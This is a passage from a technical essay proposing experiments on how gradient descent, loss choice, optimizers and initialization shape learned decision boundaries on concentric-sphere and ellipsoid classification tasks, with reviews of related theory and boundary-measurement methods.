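No sphere separates these classes, because the inner surface extends 1.41 from the centre along its long axes, while the outer surface extends only 1.06 along its short ones. But in 500 dimensions almost every random direction is a balanced mixture of long and short axes. A sphere of radius 1.15 would therefore misclassify only about 1 in 10¹⁶ inner points, and even fewer outer ones, so testing on random points could not distinguish it from the true function.

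The main measurement is the average learned coefficient along the short axes divided by the average along the long axes. This ratio is 3 for the true function and 1 for a sphere, and it starts near 1 in a randomly initialized network. The test for errors is to rescale the axes so that the two surfaces become spheres of radius 1 and R = 1.3, then check whether every coefficient lies between 1/R² and 1.

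With unlimited data, the expected loss favours the true function here, as it does on the spheres, because only the true function gives all points in a class the same logit. At the confidence of the perfect-start run, the sphere's expected loss would be about 40% higher. So if training follows the loss, the ratio should rise towards 3 on fresh data.

A learner biased only toward the simplest function consistent with the labels would keep the ratio near 1, even with a million examples, because a sphere fits them all and takes far fewer numbers to describe. If geometry and error rates are the whole explanation, training should stall wherever mistakes become too rare to correct, and the final ratio should depend on where training starts. Starting some runs at the sphere and others at the true ellipsoid would help test this.

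Margin theory predicts that training on a million examples eventually yields the true ellipsoid, so this test can distinguish a preference for wide margins from a preference for truth only if the training set is smaller. Below about 250,000 examples, the maximum-margin ellipsoid should be warped, so the two preferences would lead to different solutions.

A useful control would stretch the original spheres into the same two surfaces, so that half the coordinates vary more than the others. Undoing the stretch would recover the original problem exactly. The network could represent the same classifiers in both cases, so any systematic difference in results would have to come from the starting weights or the optimizer.

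### Sample size, dimension and the gap

Part of the sample-size sweep already exists. When Gilmer and colleagues compared trained networks with the geometric optimum, they included quadratic networks trained on up to 100,000 points, with four random starts at each sample size. They did not report the share of correct axis coefficients, but anyone with the saved weights could calculate it in seconds.

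A fuller sweep would run from 100,000 to 16 million examples, with at least ten starts at each size. It should compare networks both at equal training loss and after equal numbers of steps, because a warp of a given size matters less once typical logits are large.

The earlier rough calculation, in which the boundary adapts to chance imbalances in the sample, gives a definite prediction. At a given level of confidence, the warp should grow in proportion to

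n^1.5/√N

where n is the dimension and N the number of examples. Four times as much data should halve the warp, and doubling the dimension should require eight times as much data to keep it constant. Margin theory instead predicts a change at about n² examples, so doubling the dimension should require only four times as much, provided that training reaches extremely low losses. Sweeping both n and N would show which rule fits better.

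If only rare mistakes corrected the boundary, extra data should stop helping once the network made almost no mistakes on the training set. If gradient descent strongly preferred spheres, the boundary would be round at every sample size. The million-example run already contradicts this second prediction, at least for a million steps of Adam.

Changing R needs more care because it also changes which coefficients count as correct. The allowed interval runs from 0.83 to 1 when R is 1.1, and from 0.25 to 1 when R is 2. The share of correct coefficients could therefore rise with R even if the boundary were no rounder, so the experiment should also report the spread of the coefficients. The interval is more than four times as wide at R = 2 as at R = 1.1, but at typical logits of ±3, the sampling calculation has the share of coefficients outside it falling only from about two thirds to a little over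 two fifths.

### Loss, optimizer and starting weights

Squared error turns each label into an equation, so the true boundary becomes the only exact fit at about 125,000 examples. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error should therefore produce a sudden improvement near that number. Runs at 60,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 250,000 examples would show whether training finds the true boundary. If squared error recovered the ellipsoidal target from 150,000 examples while cross-entropy failed with a million, the loss function would be the most likely cause of the failure.

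The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as a research problem which optimizers and architectures most strongly tilt training towards helpful models. The ellipsoidal target is a small version of this problem with a known answer. One could train the same network with plain gradient descent, Adam and spectral gradient descent, first with the target's axes along the coordinate axes and then with both the data and the starting weights rotated. Only Adam's result should change by more than the rotation itself. Lowering Adam's learning rate at the end of training would test the suspicion that its constant step size causes part of the warp.

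Spectral gradient descent is a simplified form of Muon, a recent optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. If the singular value decomposition of the gradient is UΣVᵀ, the update uses UVᵀ, which keeps the singular directions but gives them equal size. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with plain gradient descent on a quadratic network. The target was the square of one coordinate, and the inputs varied most along another coordinate that did not affect the target.

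Early in training, plain gradient descent amplified the irrelevant direction much faster than the relevant one, while spectral gradient descent made all directions grow at the same rate. The spectral method therefore matched the target sooner. The theory assumes squared error and unlimited data, but the advantage persisted in experiments with finite samples and other patterns of variance.

This is the nearest existing test of optimizers, and it also shows why the spheres are poorly suited to comparing them. An optimizer that makes all directions grow equally might appear to have learned the true function on the spheres only because the correct coefficients are equal. On the ellipsoidal target, it would have to learn how the axes differ.

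Experiments should also vary the size of the starting weights separately. Vardi describes a model in which each weight is the difference of two squares, u² − v², and training starts with u = v. The model computes zero at the start however large u and v are, yet their size affects the final solution. As the starting values approach zero, gradient flow on squared error minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions with few nonzero weights. With very large starting values, it minimises the sum of the weights' squares instead.

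One could train the quadratic network with its usual starting weights multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The learned boundary should keep much of its random initial shape when the weights start large. If they start small, directions that by chance grow early could outgrow the others, leaving some coefficients too low. Before comparing matrices, one should subtract the round part of each, because even badly warped ellipsoids look similar when their average coefficient dominates.

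### Computed and random ellipsoids

We can compute the maximum-margin ellipsoid directly. If we write the logit as xᵀAx + b and require A to have no negative eigenvalues, the margin problem is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. The computation would be manageable in 50 dimensions, where A has 1,275 free entries.

With 1,500 training examples in 50 dimensions, the maximum-margin boundary should be warped, and with 10,000 it should match the true ellipsoid. If the trained network's boundary approached the computed one in both cases as the loss fell, that would be good evidence that gradient descent is biased towards wide margins. If it approached the true ellipsoid even with 1,500 examples, margin theory would not fully explain the result.

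Ellipsoids sampled at random from those that fit the data would provide a baseline for training with no preference among them. A sampler can start from any ellipsoid that fits, pick a random direction in the space of coefficients, and jump to a random point along that line that still fits. Repeating this many times gives a representative sample. On the geometric view, a trained boundary should look like a typical member of this sample.

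However, which solutions count as "typical" depends on how they are sampled. Random weights in a very wide network give nearly round ellipsoids, while evenly sampled matrices don't, so the experiment should include both. Random solutions on the spheres should get better with width because the target is round, whereas those in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* got worse. If the target is an ellipsoid, the random solutions should still have a round boundary, which would be wrong.

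*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, 2023) proposes expressing such comparisons in bits, as the negative logarithm of the fraction of functions fitting the training data that also generalize. If perfect ellipsoids are 1 in 10¹⁹⁴, as in the earlier example with random coefficients, something other than the labels must supply about 645 bits. The measure doesn't identify the source of that information, and its value depends on the choice of candidate functions.

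### How many examples recover a quadratic network

Recent theoretical work partly answers the sample-size question for squared error. In this work, a teacher network with fixed weights labels random inputs with its numerical output, and a student network is trained to recover the teacher's function. Each input coordinate is normally distributed, so the inputs are not confined to two surfaces.

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the lowest error that any method could achieve. Let κ be the number of hidden units in the teacher divided by the input dimension n. In high dimensions and without noise, perfect recovery becomes possible at

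N ≈ (κ − κ²/2)·n² if κ ≤ 1

N ≈ n²/2 if κ ≥ 1

The second line gives 125,000 examples in 500 dimensions, which agrees with a count of the matrix's free entries. The derivation relied on unproved conjectures, but *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work proved the result.

Erba and colleagues showed that when the student has at least n hidden units, a penalty on the squared size of its weights becomes a penalty on the nuclear norm of the learned matrix, which favours low rank. In this setting every local minimum of the loss is global, so gradient descent reaches a global minimum if it converges to a minimum. The errors in their gradient-descent runs in 300 dimensions closely matched the predictions.

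For a teacher with 100 hidden units and 500 inputs, their formulas and Maillard and colleagues' give these numbers:

| Condition for perfect recovery | Examples needed |
|---|---:|
| Best possible method | 45,000 |
| Training with a vanishingly small weight penalty | about 64,000 |
| Any network that fits the data exactly | 85,000 |

With between 64,000 and 85,000 examples, many wrong functions fit the data perfectly, but the preference for low rank selects the true function. The bias helps here because the target has low rank. For a teacher with 500 or more hidden units, all three numbers rise to 125,000 and the advantage disappears. The sphere and the proposed ellipsoid both have full rank, so this bias should not help with either.

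Maillard and colleagues ran gradient descent without a penalty, starting from weights drawn in the same way as the teacher's, and found about twice the lowest possible error. Averaging the predictions from many starts brought the error close to the minimum. Random draws from the solutions that fit the data would behave the same way, because the teacher and each draw differ from the average solution by the same typical squared amount. In this setting, then, gradient descent seems to add no preference beyond the one in its starting weights, although Maillard and colleagues observed this only in experiments and leave a proof open.

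*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) analyses SGD on targets built from several perpendicular directions, each with its own weight. The student can match those weights by adjusting the lengths of its hidden weight vectors. The setup is close to the ellipsoidal test, except that the labels are numbers instead of classes.

Class labels remain the harder case, since each gives only an inequality. Maillard and colleagues' general formula allows other kinds of label, so it might also give the best achievable error when labels record only which side of a boundary each point is on. Extending the formula to points on two surfaces would provide a proper benchmark for the spheres.

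### Questions that theory leaves open

Vardi's survey gives several reasons why such results do not yet extend to ordinary networks. Theorists cannot fully describe the bias even for a single ReLU unit trained with squared error, because no informative function of its weights can specify which exact fit gradient flow will reach. However, the weights it reaches have a norm at most twice the smallest norm of any weights that fit the data exactly.

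Matrix factorization has a similar gap. Gunasekar and colleagues' conjecture about the nuclear norm is false in general, and Vardi reports evidence that training from very small weights instead resembles a greedy search for low rank. Erba and colleagues' nuclear-norm result does not conflict with this, because their penalty is explicit.

Another open question is how a preference among parameters translates into a preference among functions. For example, gradient descent with a large step size cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply, but parameters in both sharp and flat regions may give the same function. The quadratic network is a good place to study this, since simple algebra gives its boundary from its weights. Vardi also lists as open questions the bias of non-homogeneous networks and why training misses robust networks that exist.

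### Measuring boundaries without a formula

Most networks have no axis coefficients to inspect, and a failed attack is weak evidence that a network makes no errors. Tang and colleagues found it hard to make ordinary adversarial examples for their undersized network, even though it ignored some directions entirely and so mislabelled the outer points along them.

When we know the true function, the slope of the logit offers a cheaper test. If the boundary is a sphere, the logit rises fastest straight out from the centre. For a quadratic network with no errors on the original spheres, the steepest direction can differ from this by at most about 15 degrees:

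cos(largest tilt) = 2R/(1 + R²)

A larger tilt at any single point proves that at least one axis coefficient is wrong. For the ellipsoid that is wrong along every axis, the tilt is about 27 degrees at a typical point, so measuring the slope at one point would usually reveal an error that billions of random labels could not. In a ReLU network, the slope jumps between flat pieces, so a large tilt would only be a reason to search further.

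*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring a network's decision boundary without a formula for the true function. Starting from an image, the method searches for the shortest change that alters the network's answer, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on. It also measures the boundary's curvature and its distance from the image in random directions between these.

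In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary grew slowly over the first 50 directions, so the boundary was close to the images throughout a large region. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. The training method affected the boundary much more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

This method could show whether a ReLU network trained on the spheres has a few bad directions or hundreds, and one could calibrate it on a quadratic network with known axes. But each distance is only an upper limit, because the search may miss a closer change. Fifty directions are also a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the method does not determine whether the correct label should have changed too.

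Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate how much decision boundary a region contains. They sample random points and use a quick attack to estimate what share lie within a small distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share is proportional to the boundary's surface volume, the high-dimensional equivalent of area. In convolutional networks trained on images, less boundary was associated with better accuracy, but the relationship was less consistent in fully connected networks.

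Between the two spheres, with ordinary distances, this measure would be about 12% higher for the ellipsoid that is wrong along every axis than for a sphere, because the boundary is tilted almost everywhere. It could therefore detect a warp that causes almost no random errors. However, it gives one total for a region, so it would not locate the errors, and a true boundary might itself be large and complicated. Bekasov and Murray found on the spheres that the attack also becomes unreliable far from the boundary in networks trained for a long time, where the slopes can round to zero.
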